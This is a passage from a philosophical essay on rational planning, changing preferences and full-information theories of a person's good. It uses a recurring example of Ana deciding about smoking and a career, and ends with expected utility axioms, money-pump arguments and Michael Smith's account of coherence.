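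Parfit supports the critical version by imagining a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one to suffer, and that the calendar is only a convention. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Parfit also imagines a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away, and so would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks in eleven months. Parfit is more cautious about the common tendency to care less about pain the further off it is, but he finds it hard to believe that a single week's delay could halve a pain's importance.

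An advocate of plans might say that the first man's trouble is disunity, because when Tuesday comes he will care about the pain like anyone else and regret every appointment he has made. This is true, but Parfit's diagnosis is that the mere fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and we can say this on Monday without waiting to see what the man will feel later. Parfit holds that a person's reason for doing something is usually not a desire but something that makes it worth doing. Someone's reason for reading a book, for example, might be that it is witty, not that he wants to read it. A follower of Hume will ask what makes wit worth having if nobody wants it.

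*Parfit's P* quotes Parfit's conclusion that we should reject the self-interest theory and accept the critical version of its rival. Rabinowicz describes him as favouring neutrality between persons and between times. These positions are compatible, because a critical theorist can hold that reason requires equal concern for everyone, or for every part of one's life. But the theorist has to defend that requirement directly, and cannot derive it from the fact that Ana has a plan.

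### Plans that settle the question

Nagel and Parfit disagree about which desires or times give Ana reasons. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, asks instead what planning does for people who have limited time and attention and need to coordinate their activities. Suppose Ana decided in January to quit smoking. Her intention differs from an ordinary desire because it settles whether she will quit. It also gives her problems to solve, such as what to do at parties, and rules out options that don't fit, such as buying a carton because it is cheap. Bratman thinks rational planners keep their intentions consistent, find means to carry them out, and do not drop them too easily.

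Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of a later book by Bratman, describes his original justification as having two tiers. Following these norms as a general practice helps people achieve much of what they care about, and this supports following them in particular cases. Ana judges poorly whether to smoke at eleven at night, so she will probably do better if she treats the matter as closed.

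However, an agent may reconsider her plan. Shemmer imagines someone whose policy is to stop after two glasses of wine. When a friend on the way to the bar offers another, it makes sense to apply the policy without thinking, because there is no time to think well. But suppose the conversation turns to philosophy and the group carefully discusses the merits of drinking policies. The drinker can no longer cite lack of time as a reason not to reconsider. If the drinker's current desires favour a third glass, the general usefulness of policies doesn't show why this drinker should follow this one. Bratman accepts that it is risky to argue directly from the benefits of a general habit to what someone should do on a particular occasion.

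Bratman therefore adds a second defence in *Rational Planning Agency*. He argues that the practical benefits of planning do not fully explain why a person should follow its norms in a particular case, and that these norms also reflect what self-government requires. If Ana gives up smoking every morning and starts again every night, she acts intentionally at each moment but never directs her life for longer than a day. If she keeps to her decision, she governs herself over time, which most people want to do. Bratman regards that end as deeply entrenched in people like us but contingent, so his defence is weaker for someone who doesn't care about it.

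*Guard against temptation* asks how anyone can follow a plan that goes against their current judgment. It proposes that a person can reason either as the individual of this moment or as the person who lasts over time, much as a footballer can ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" If Ana identifies with the person who decided in January and will wake up tomorrow, resisting the cigarette makes sense to her. This explains how willpower is possible, but it doesn't settle whether she ought to see herself that way tonight.

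Planning can also serve an addiction. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues against Bratman that an unwilling addict can plan and have stable intentions without his actions being attributable to him as an agent. Imagine Ana buys cigarettes in bulk, arranges her lessons around smoking breaks and hides a lighter in her violin case, while wishing she didn't smoke. Her arrangements are consistent and may last for decades. Bratman could reply that self-government also depends on a person's policies about which desires to treat as reasons, and that Ana has no policy of treating her craving as one. That seems right, but then a plan's authority comes from the policies a person endorses, and a plan can be efficient without having that authority.

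Shemmer tries to make such policies robust enough to survive reconsideration. He compares them to a constitution, which a legislature cannot amend by an ordinary majority. A policy protected in this way excludes some desires as grounds for breaking or repealing it, even while the person is reconsidering it. He justifies this partly by observing that people are often mistaken about what they care about. Tonight Ana may think she cares about the cigarette when she really cares about a rest from practising and the company of the other smokers on the steps. If so, a protected policy guards her real concerns against a mistake. It would be much harder to justify protecting her plan against a new concern that involved no mistake.

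### When the plan changes the planner

Ana's craving will pass, and tomorrow she will be glad if she resisted it. But some changes last, and a plan may bring them about. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Expecting his ideals to fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. The problem, as Lenman (2009) puts it in *The Politics of the Self*, is that the young man is contemptuous of the conservative he expects to become, who will in turn be ashamed of his youthful folly.

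Temporal neutrality doesn't clearly help here. If both outlooks count equally, the answer may depend on how many years he holds each, which seems an odd way to decide who should own the land. The present-aim theory would let him act on his ideals at twenty-five and try to undo the result at fifty. Bratman's account explains why he values keeping to his decision, but the older man could make an equally stable plan to get the estates back.

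Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers a person whose preferences depend on which life she chooses. If she marries, she will develop such high standards for marriage that she will prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will prefer being married. She therefore has no stable set of preferences by which to judge the choice.

Bykvist then adjusts the case to show that the problem can be worse than instability. In the version below, a positive number means she would feel favourably about a life, a negative number means she would feel unfavourably, and zero means she would be indifferent.

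| | Her attitude to the married life | Her attitude to the single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she is married | 0 | −2 |
| If she is single | 8 | 6 |

She now prefers marriage whichever life she leads, since 0 is higher than −2 and 8 is higher than 6. If people's preferences determine what is better for them, marriage must be better for her. But it is also plausible that a life is good for someone if and only if they would feel favourably about it while living it. By that test, the single life is good for her, because she would rate it at 6, and the married life is not, because she would rate it at 0. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is. Marriage is therefore both better and not better for her, which is a contradiction.

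The rule about preferences causes a problem even without the rule about what is good. Suppose that as an orchestral player Ana would rank the office first, the orchestra second and teaching third. As a teacher she would rank the orchestra first, teaching second and the office third. As an office worker she would rank teaching first, the office second and the orchestra third. Each ranking is consistent. But she would prefer the orchestra to teaching both as a player and as a teacher, teaching to the office both as a teacher and as an office worker, and the office to the orchestra both as an office worker and as a player. The rule therefore ranks the three careers in a circle, each better than one and worse than another.

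More information resolves some of these conflicts. A person who wants to be married only if she will keep wanting it will lose interest when she learns that she won't. Information doesn't resolve conflicts over ideals in this way, because people do not hold ideals on the condition that they will keep them. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he will have become dishonest and stopped caring by then. The person also can't rely on the preferences she will actually have. If the orchestra would make Ana prefer the orchestra and the office would make her prefer the office, she would need to know which job she was going to take before she could work out which was better, and by then she would have nothing left to decide.

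Bykvist's solution is to give up the rule about preferences and compare how the woman would feel about each life while leading it. In the table, marriage scores 0 and the single life scores 6, so the single life is better for her, even though she would spend it wishing she were married. This method requires comparing the strength of attitudes between different possible versions of a person, but Bykvist notes that we already make such comparisons between people, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

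The method is attractive for a choice between fiddling and philosophy, one of Bykvist's own examples. It is less attractive if one of the lives would make Ana easier to please. Suppose the office job would dull her ambitions until small things delighted her, while the orchestra would leave her proud but rarely content. The comparison then favours the office job. Bykvist restricts his conclusion to lives that are equally worthwhile in themselves, but a theory based only on desires provides no way to apply that restriction. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant within each life, so his method doesn't settle the nobleman's dispute with his older self.

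### Choosing for someone you do not yet know

Bykvist's comparison requires facts about how Ana would feel in each life. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know such facts before making some important choices. Some experiences teach a person something they could not learn any other way, and some also change what the person cares about most. Having a first child may do both. Ana can read about parenthood and question her friends, but according to Paul she cannot know what it would be like for her, and so cannot assign it a value as standard decision theory requires. Even if she could, she would still have to decide whether to use the preferences she has now or those of the mother she would become. Paul suggests that such a choice can be rational if Ana makes it on other grounds, such as whether she wants to discover who she would become.

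This is a serious problem for Ana as a planner, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about which life would be better for her. She might also learn something from how similar people have fared, even if she can't imagine their experience. The conflict between her present and future preferences is harder to deal with, because it would remain even if she knew everything.

Richard Pettigrew addresses that conflict in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's selves at different times somewhat like the members of a group, and proposes that Ana evaluate each outcome by a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves assign to it. Suppose she now rates life as a childless musician at 8 and life as a mother at 4. If she stays childless, she will later rate that life at 6, and if she has a child, she will later rate motherhood at 9. Leaving her past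 selves aside, if her present and future selves have equal weight, the musician's life scores 7 and motherhood 6.5. If her future self has twice the weight of her present one, the musician's life scores about 6.7 and motherhood about 7.3.

So the result depends on the weights. Pettigrew thinks past selves can have a claim too, for instance because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The girl who gave up her weekends to practise would then have some say in whether Ana abandons the violin. This position is more flexible than equal concern for all times or exclusive concern for the present, since each of those is one way of assigning the weights. But it doesn't settle the dispute between them. If Ana at twenty-five chooses weights that suit her present outlook, a future self who disagrees can complain that the procedure was unfair, and calculating the average more carefully won't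 answer the complaint.

### How much unity people need

Lenman argues that the need for unity over time is a contingent fact about human beings. He imagines creatures who want only to go on eating plankton, which is always plentiful, and who don't care what they did earlier or what will happen next. They would have no use for plans, but people do have a use for them, because they care about careers and friendships that last for years. Lenman borrows an example from G. K. Chesterton of a man who wants to make the world blue. The man would make slow progress if he painted a blade of grass every day, but none if he changed his favourite colour every day. Lenman thinks that someone who kept changing his mind like this would be bad at living, though not necessarily bad at logic.

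Lenman's ideal is a life whose choices a person could accept from the points of view they hold at different times, but he doesn't make this ideal supreme. He describes a teenager called Derek who falls in with neo-Nazis and later starts to see that their ideology is hateful nonsense. It would be stupid of Derek to remain a Nazi for the sake of consistency. His younger self would despise the decent man he becomes, but Derek can ignore that objection because it is unreasonable. Derek makes this judgment from within his later outlook, which Lenman accepts because people can only criticize some of their values by relying on others.

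The unity that remains depends on shared concerns. When Ana gives her cigarettes to a friend and asks him not to return them, however much she pleads tonight, she acts on a concern for her health. She had that concern this morning, will still have it while she pleads and tomorrow, and will probably have it at sixty. The nobleman asks his wife for the same kind of favour. But the man who later begs her to release him may have thought about it for years, and he may never thank her for refusing.

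## Does full information give desires authority?

Ana's craving and her concern for her health are both desires, and we still need a reason to side with one of them. Perhaps we should side with the desires she would keep if she knew more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples that make this attractive. A thirsty man stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Loeb himself would be less keen to leave philosophy to become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less. In each case the new desire seems better, and the information seems to explain why.

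### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls whatever he desires "good". One objection is that people often want things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that will make them ill. Sidgwick explains that they foresee the illness but don't feel it in advance, so the thought of it has too little effect on what they want. Things can also disappoint us when we get them, quite apart from their consequences. What a person desires is therefore only their "apparent good".

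The strength of a desire also doesn't measure how good its object is. Sensible people train themselves not to long for fine weather or perfect health, which they can't get by trying, but they don't think these things any less good. Sidgwick therefore suggests that the desirable is what a person would desire if they thought they could attain it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. Ana may know the statistics on lung disease, but with a perfect forecast she would also know what it is like to be out of breath halfway up the stairs.

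A person's good on the whole has to take account of consequences too. Sidgwick therefore defines it by what the person would want now if they accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to them. He rejects later regret as a test because some choices change what people want. A man may live and die as a "contented pig", regretting nothing, when he might have been something better. Bykvist's method favoured the office job if it would dull Ana's ambitions and make her easier to please. On Sidgwick's definition, Ana compares the options while she still has her ambitions, and she may well be horrified at the prospect.

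This definition refers only to facts, actual or hypothetical. It includes no judgment of value and no "dictate of Reason", and Sidgwick grants that it is intelligible and admissible. But he prefers to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, because he thinks common sense treats the calm desire for one's good on the whole as authoritative when another desire conflicts with it. He apparently doubts that even a perfect forecast could supply this authority.

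### Brandt's test

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to avoid appealing to reason's commands. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that in Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), to call a thing good is to say that one would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind every well-supported fact that would have a specific effect on their desires. The facts come from the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence, and nobody tells the person what to want. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, quotes Brandt's claim that a rational desire "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth".

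The repetition matters because people acquire many desires and aversions by association. Suppose a girl's parents punished her for playing, and she grew up unable to relax. Brandt counts her aversion to relaxing as irrational if it would fade when she kept reminding herself that nobody will punish her now. Ana's urgent wish for a secure income similarly dates from the time her family lost its home. Rawls accepted that wish if it fitted her plan. For Brandt, the wish is rational only if it would survive her reminding herself, often and vividly, how her circumstances differ from her parents'. If it wouldn't, the office job loses much of its appeal.

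The test gives a less certain result for smoking. Piper imagines a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but who finds sixty too far away to worry about. Facts and logic might extinguish her desire to smoke, and then she would not need a stronger desire to defeat it. But if nicotine dependence sustains Ana's craving, the craving may survive no matter how often she pictures hospital wards. Brandt would then have to call it rational, although Ana doesn't think cigarettes are worth having. The verdict also depends on what scientists have discovered. A smoker in 1920 could have reviewed all the available evidence without learning that smoking causes lung cancer.

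A fact can also change a desire without counting against it. Traditional violin strings are made from sheep's intestines. If Ana dwelt on this every day in enough detail, she might lose her taste for playing, and Brandt would have to say her love of the violin had been irrational. This seems wrong, since she has learned nothing that makes playing less worthwhile.

Brandt's test can be read in two ways, which Piper compares with two readings of Mill. Mill held that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Their preference might make it the higher pleasure, or their experience might help them recognize that it already was. Likewise, surviving Brandt's test might make a desire rational, or might only be a sign that it is. Brandt wants a test free of value judgments, so he needs the first reading. But then he can't dismiss Ana's disgust at the strings as an irrelevant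 side effect.

### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) changes the question from what a fully informed version of a person would want for itself to what it would want for the person as they actually are. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the reason for this change with the example of an uneducated labourer. The labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics, enjoys proving theorems, and would love to spend the evening on a difficult problem, but this has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. On Railton's account, the informed self, who is vividly aware of the facts and makes no errors of reasoning, instead considers the labourer's situation and forms wishes about what he should want or pursue. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal adviser.

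Railton's test differs most clearly from Brandt's if Ana's craving would not survive full information. After cognitive psychotherapy, she would have no craving to relieve and so no use for nicotine gum. But the actual Ana still has the craving, so her adviser would probably want her to buy the gum. Railton's test also adds something to Brandt's if the craving would survive. The adviser may feel the craving herself and still want Ana not to give in to it, much as a smoker may hope that her daughter never starts.

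In Ana's choice of career, Brandt's test uses the preferences she would have after thinking long and vividly about the orchestra, the school and the office. Railton's adviser, a fully informed version of Ana, may have outgrown some of these preferences. Perhaps she knows the pleasures of conducting so well that teaching beginners would bore her. But she also knows that the actual Ana has no talent for conducting and would be happy with her pupils, so she may want the actual Ana to teach.

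Railton calls what the adviser would choose a person's "objective interests". Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* describes the account as holding that this kind of value consists in natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions. Ana can be wrong about her interests, as she can about her plan, but her interests still depend on what she would want.

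The adviser also needs a way to get from her own desires to what she wants for Ana. Shemmer compares her to a man who, for his own benefit, wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. If the adviser wanted leisure for herself and hard work for Ana, we wouldn't conclude that hard work was good for Ana. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what we were trying to define. Shemmer suggests a weaker requirement, that someone Ana has good reason to trust could in principle see the justification for the advice. This excludes perverse advice, but it relies on an idea of what is reasonable that information alone doesn't provide.

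### Would Ana recognize her adviser?

The more the adviser knows, the less she may resemble Ana. Noggle (1999) describes in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* how a series of sensible corrections leads to this result. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly believes she is allergic. Dave is lonely and would love a cat, but has never thought of getting one. It seems fair to correct Cathy's belief and to tell Dave what he is missing. Other people need to experience opera before they want to go, or need some training to enjoy it. A shy man might even have to lose his shyness before he could see the appeal of being a comedian.

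By this stage we are changing the person's character, and the facts don't determine which character to choose. Noggle observes that a more spiritual version of himself might want a life of meditation, while a more worldly version might want an M.B.A. A character trait isn't correct or incorrect the way a belief is, so we would already need to know what makes a life good before we could call one trait ideal.

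Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, uses the term "birds-eye point of view" for the imagined standpoint from which a person would grasp all their possible lives. She objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser with this standpoint may care about different things. Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathize with the friends to appreciate how they feel. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may be no more interested in the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate is in the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-lover. Murphy (1999) compares Rosati's objection to a complaint about Rawls's veil of ignorance, that an agreement between imaginary people can't bind real ones.

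The comparison with chocolate is a little unfair to Railton, because his adviser would not order chocolate cake for someone who hates it. The example of the friends is harder for him to answer, because the adviser might want the woman to become kinder, and she might see no benefit to herself in doing so.

Rosati is not sure how far her objection goes. In a passage that Shemmer quotes, she allows that we can grant the informed self authority if it "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" the wider view. This seems a sensible test. Suppose Ana's adviser has grown tired of music after living through every career in imagination, and recommends the office. Ana wanted to know what touring was like and whether she would enjoy it, not how she would feel about music if she were exhausted by it.

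Rosati also argues that the theory cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because it identifies people with their current motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motivations. On that view, Ana's adviser would start from both her craving and her wish not to be ruled by nicotine.

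Rosati's other argument is that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy, since eating one doesn't change your taste for the other. But it takes a certain kind of person to appreciate a life of sympathy, and a different kind to appreciate a life of insensitivity. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that, according to Norlin, they would have no settled character from which to prefer either. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his earlier example of first kisses. A person who had experienced many of their possible first kisses could not experience another as someone who had never been kissed would.

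Norlin thinks that Rosati has found vexing problems but has not proved that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to *full* information. A theory could instead appeal to what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing, and Brandt requires only the information available at the time. But these weaker requirements make it harder to answer Larmore. If Ana, at twenty-five, could not have appreciated the touring ensemble, a theory limited to what she was then able to know cannot imply that she was wrong to turn it down.

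### Why correct desires at all?

*Why Idealize?* (Enoch 2005) raises a different problem, which would remain even if the adviser were possible and Ana trusted her completely. People change the battery in a watch because they want it to show the right time, and the right time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be correct and there would be nothing to repair. In Brandt's and Railton's theories, desires make things good, so it is unclear why the desires need correcting. If the reason is that informed desires are better at detecting what is good, then its goodness doesn't depend on the desires.

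Sobel sets out the answers that Enoch considers. One is that informed desires give more plausible results, since nobody thinks that drinking poison is good for a thirsty man. Enoch replies that philosophers could devise many theories to fit the results they want, so a theory needs a further reason in its favour. Another answer is that we already treat desires this way, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them find out more about it. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many of the leading theorists were doing this.

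Sobel replies that there are facts for the informed person to discover, but they are facts about what the options are like. Someone who wants to know which flavour of ice cream they like best can clear their palate between samples, vary the order and make sure they are equally hungry each time. These precautions help them find out how each flavour tastes, and nobody has to assume that there is one they ought to prefer. If Ana wants the orchestra post because she wrongly thinks the players seldom travel, her desire is, in Sobel's words, "for the option as it is falsely imagined to be". Someone who believes that desires make things good therefore has a reason to favour informed desires, because they are more truly desires for their objects.

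Enoch also argues that the theory loses its appeal once it departs from what people actually want, because the appeal lay in tying a person's good to the person as they are. Sobel doesn't think something must match a person's present desires to suit them. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to avoid asking for fear that the answer might give them alien desires.

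This is a good reply to Enoch, but it justifies only some corrections. The fact about violin strings gives Ana no better idea of what playing is like, so Sobel's argument doesn't support trusting the desires she would have after dwelling on that fact. It doesn't settle the cigarette case either. Ana knows exactly what smoking is like and, with a perfect forecast, would also know what the illness would be like. If she still craved the cigarette more than she feared the illness, she would be desiring the cigarette as it really is. On Sobel's theory, she would then have no reason to resist unless her other informed desires outweighed the craving.

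### When ideal selves disagree

Correcting Ana's desires might produce several informed Anas, rather than the one we have assumed so far. A proposal from 2022 describes an environmentalist whose informed selves include a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology and a terrorist who blows up power stations. All of them start from the same desires and have made them consistent, but the terrorist despises the others' caution and the violence appals them. It is unclear why we should favour the self most like the actual person, since we consulted informed selves because the actual person is often mistaken.

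One option under the proposal is to let the informed selves vote. Each could give two points to its favourite of three careers, one point to the next and none to the last. If the voters were the player, the teacher and the office worker whose rankings formed a circle, each career would come first once, second once and last once, so all three would tie with three points. A more elaborate procedure might break the tie, but Ana could hardly work out the result of such an election before deciding what to do, and even if she could, it might not move her.

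The proposal's preferred solution is to let the actual person choose which informed self to trust. Ana should do what is wanted for her by the informed self she would choose if she could survey them all and the lives they recommend. That self acts like a trustee, using its own judgment to look after Ana's interests rather than simply carrying out her present wishes. People already do something like this when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

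One objection is that this gives the final decision to the ill-informed person whose desires needed correcting. But all the candidates are fully informed and consistent, so Ana can't go wrong by preferring one of them. She also isn't free to switch later without considering what has happened since. If she trusts the player and spends five years practising, her informed selves at thirty will take those years into account.

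The solution keeps Ana in charge of her own life, and it may be the best one available to someone who thinks her good depends on her desires. But her choice among the informed selves depends on which one happens to appeal to her as she is now. If she had been more cautious, she might have trusted the office worker instead, and more information could not show that either choice was a mistake.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

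Some economists, including Robert Sugden, doubt that people have informed preferences. They object to the idea that each person has an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences show through once we remove the person's mistakes. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, presents their objection as a dilemma. If informed preferences are actual mental states, there is no general reason to believe that they exist. If they are only what the person would prefer in other circumstances, we may learn little from them about what is good for the person as they are.

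Fumagalli considers the godlike adviser untenable and asks only for accurate information about the available options and a fair degree of consistency. He thinks we can say what conditions a preference must meet without claiming that the person formed it by a particular mental process or had it all along.

To show that this can work in practice, he describes a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is better for someone than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. Suppose Ana always refuses cigarettes in the morning and always accepts them late at night. If the time of day doesn't matter to her welfare, her choices conflict, and the method doesn't determine which option is better for her. We can disregard one of the choices only if she misunderstood the options when she made it and would otherwise have chosen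 differently. The method requires no inner agent, but it can't resolve the conflict if Ana understands the options equally well at both times.

Fumagalli is more confident about consistency, partly because experiments have found that people are willing to revise circular preferences when they notice the problem. He also argues that informed and consistent preferences tend to serve people's own goals better than confused ones do. That seems true, and it may be enough for an economist assessing a policy. However, critics also say that finding out what people would prefer is different from finding out what is good for them. Appealing to people's existing goals doesn't answer this criticism if those goals are in doubt.

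### Where information runs out

Information can correct a desire that rests on a mistake, as in Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink the petrol in his glass because he thinks it is gin. It can also create a desire, as when someone tries pineapple and finds that they love it. In both cases, learning what the thing is like changes whether the person wants it, and we can explain why the change is an improvement without saying that gin or pineapple has any value apart from being wanted.

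Shemmer describes a man whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but don't require, and then wants the actual man to convert too. The actual man could learn everything his informed self knows and still reasonably decline. Neither is mistaken about the facts, so information gives neither authority over the other.

Likewise, suppose Ana and the accountant each had a perfect forecast of a life in music, including how it would feel to live it. She might still want that life and he might not, unless Michael Smith is right that fully informed and coherent people would end up with the same desires. The accountant's informed self might even advise Ana to play while having no wish to play himself, because he would know that she loves music and he doesn't.

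## Would coherent agents come to want the same things?

Reasoning well involves making one's desires coherent as well as knowing the facts. People whose desires were fully coherent might end up wanting the same things, but that depends on what coherence requires. In economics and decision theory, it commonly means only that an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. Michael Smith uses a stronger sense, in which a person's desires must also support one another under general principles.

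### Four axioms and a theorem

The standard account of thin coherence comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their proof in 1947. They considered preferences between gambles in which each outcome has a known probability. A certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. On their account, a coherent agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

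- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B. Someone who wouldn't run even the slightest risk of losing a finger for the sake of a better job violates this axiom.
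- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, if the two gambles are otherwise the same. If Ana prefers the orchestra to teaching, she should prefer a coin toss between the orchestra and the office to a coin toss between teaching and the office.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. To find the expected utility, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

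EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The converse also holds. Anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

Suppose Ana most wants the orchestra post and least wants the office job. We score the orchestra 1 and the office 0. To find her score for teaching, we look for a gamble between these two that she finds as good as a guaranteed teaching job. If that gamble is a 70% chance of the orchestra and a 30% chance of the office, teaching scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Bea most wants the office job and least wants the orchestra post, so for her the office scores 1 and the orchestra 0. She is indifferent between teaching and a 60% chance of the office, with the orchestra otherwise, so teaching scores 0.6 for her.

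| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 1 | 0 |
| Teaching | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Office | 0 | 1 |
| 80% chance of the orchestra, otherwise the office | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If both could choose between teaching and the gamble in the last row, Ana would gamble and Bea would teach, and both would be choosing coherently. The table doesn't show that Ana likes teaching more than Bea does, because each scale has its own zero and its own unit. If we scored the office 20 and the orchestra 120 for Ana, teaching would score 90 and she would make all the same choices.

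Coherence of this kind will never bring Ana and Bea to want the same things. An agent can assign any numbers to a set of outcomes, and she will be coherent if she ranks gambles by expected utility. Her ranking is complete and transitive because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than" is never circular. It is continuous because a weighted average of two numbers can fall anywhere between them. It also satisfies independence, because if *a* is greater than *b*, then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c* for any probability *p* above zero. A coherent agent could therefore rank outcomes in any order, and could even prefer destroying the world to scratching a finger.

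The axioms do constrain people who already have some preferences. Suppose Ana values teaching at 0.7 but would give up a guaranteed teaching job for a 60% chance of the orchestra and a 40% chance of the office. She has made a mistake somewhere. She may care less about teaching than she thought, or perhaps she should keep the job. The axioms rule out holding both attitudes, but she has to decide which to change.

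### Money pumps and missing preferences

One reason for Ana to satisfy the axioms is that people who don't can lose money for nothing. Suppose she prefers the orchestra to teaching, teaching to the office, and the office to the orchestra, all at the same time. She has an offer from the office, and a recruiter charges £10 to exchange it for a teaching job. She pays, then pays another £10 to exchange teaching for the orchestra, and another £10 to exchange the orchestra for the office. In this series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, she prefers what she is getting at every step but ends up back where she started and £30 poorer.

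Ana can avoid this trap by looking ahead. If she knows that the recruiter will offer exactly these three exchanges, she knows that she would give up the orchestra for the office in the last one. Accepting the second exchange would leave her with the office, which she likes less than teaching, so she should stop after the first. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson constructs sequences intended to catch people who look ahead, and uses arguments of this kind to defend each of the axioms.

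His defence of completeness is the most controversial. Suppose Ana cannot rank the distant orchestra against a teaching job near her parents, even if the orchestra offers an extra £500. She prefers the orchestra with the bonus to the orchestra without it, so if she found the two original jobs equally good, the bonus would make her prefer the orchestra to teaching. It doesn't, so having no preference between two options need not mean finding them equally good.

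Suppose she has the orchestra offer with the bonus. She may exchange it for the teaching job, since she doesn't prefer what she is giving up. Later she may exchange the teaching job for the orchestra offer without the bonus, for the same reason. She has then lost £500, though neither exchange went against her preferences.

Elliott Thornley replies that Ana's preferences permit these exchanges but do not require them. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the orchestra with the bonus, this policy rules out the orchestra without it, so she keeps the teaching job. Sami Petersen has formalized a rule of this kind and proved that an agent who follows it can avoid such losses while still having incomplete preferences.

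Gustafsson's argument excludes such policies because it assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still bring about. On this principle, Ana should choose as if she had never had the bonus, since it is gone. Thornley and Petersen have to accept that two people with the same preferences and the same remaining options may have to choose differently because of their pasts. This is less strange for people who plan. Bratman's account of intentions implies that an earlier decision can properly affect what someone does next, and Ana has an obvious use for a policy that stops her from ending up with a worse version of something she turned down. The money pump therefore doesn't seem to show that she must rank every pair of lives.

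In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Thornley and Petersen in arguing that rational agents need not conform to expected utility theory. More important here, they also note that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. If completeness is not a requirement, coherence demands even less of Ana than the four axioms suggest. If it is, she must rank the orchestra and teaching against each other, but either can come first. And a money pump shows only that holding certain preferences together costs an agent money, which gives Bea no reason to like music.

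### Smith's stronger sense of coherence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that reason also applies to what people want for its own sake. Suppose Ana wants her father to recover from an illness, a nervous pupil to enjoy her first concert, and a colleague's injured hand to heal. A general desire that the people around her do well would explain and unify these desires. According to Smith, adding it would make her desires more rational. The general desire could then count against some of her other attitudes. If she is indifferent to a second pupil who is just as nervous, her indifference looks like an exception that needs explaining.

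Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, compares this to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting particular moral judgments and general principles until they support each other. He thinks that if argument puts pressure on our judgments to become more general and unified, it puts similar pressure on at least some of our final desires.

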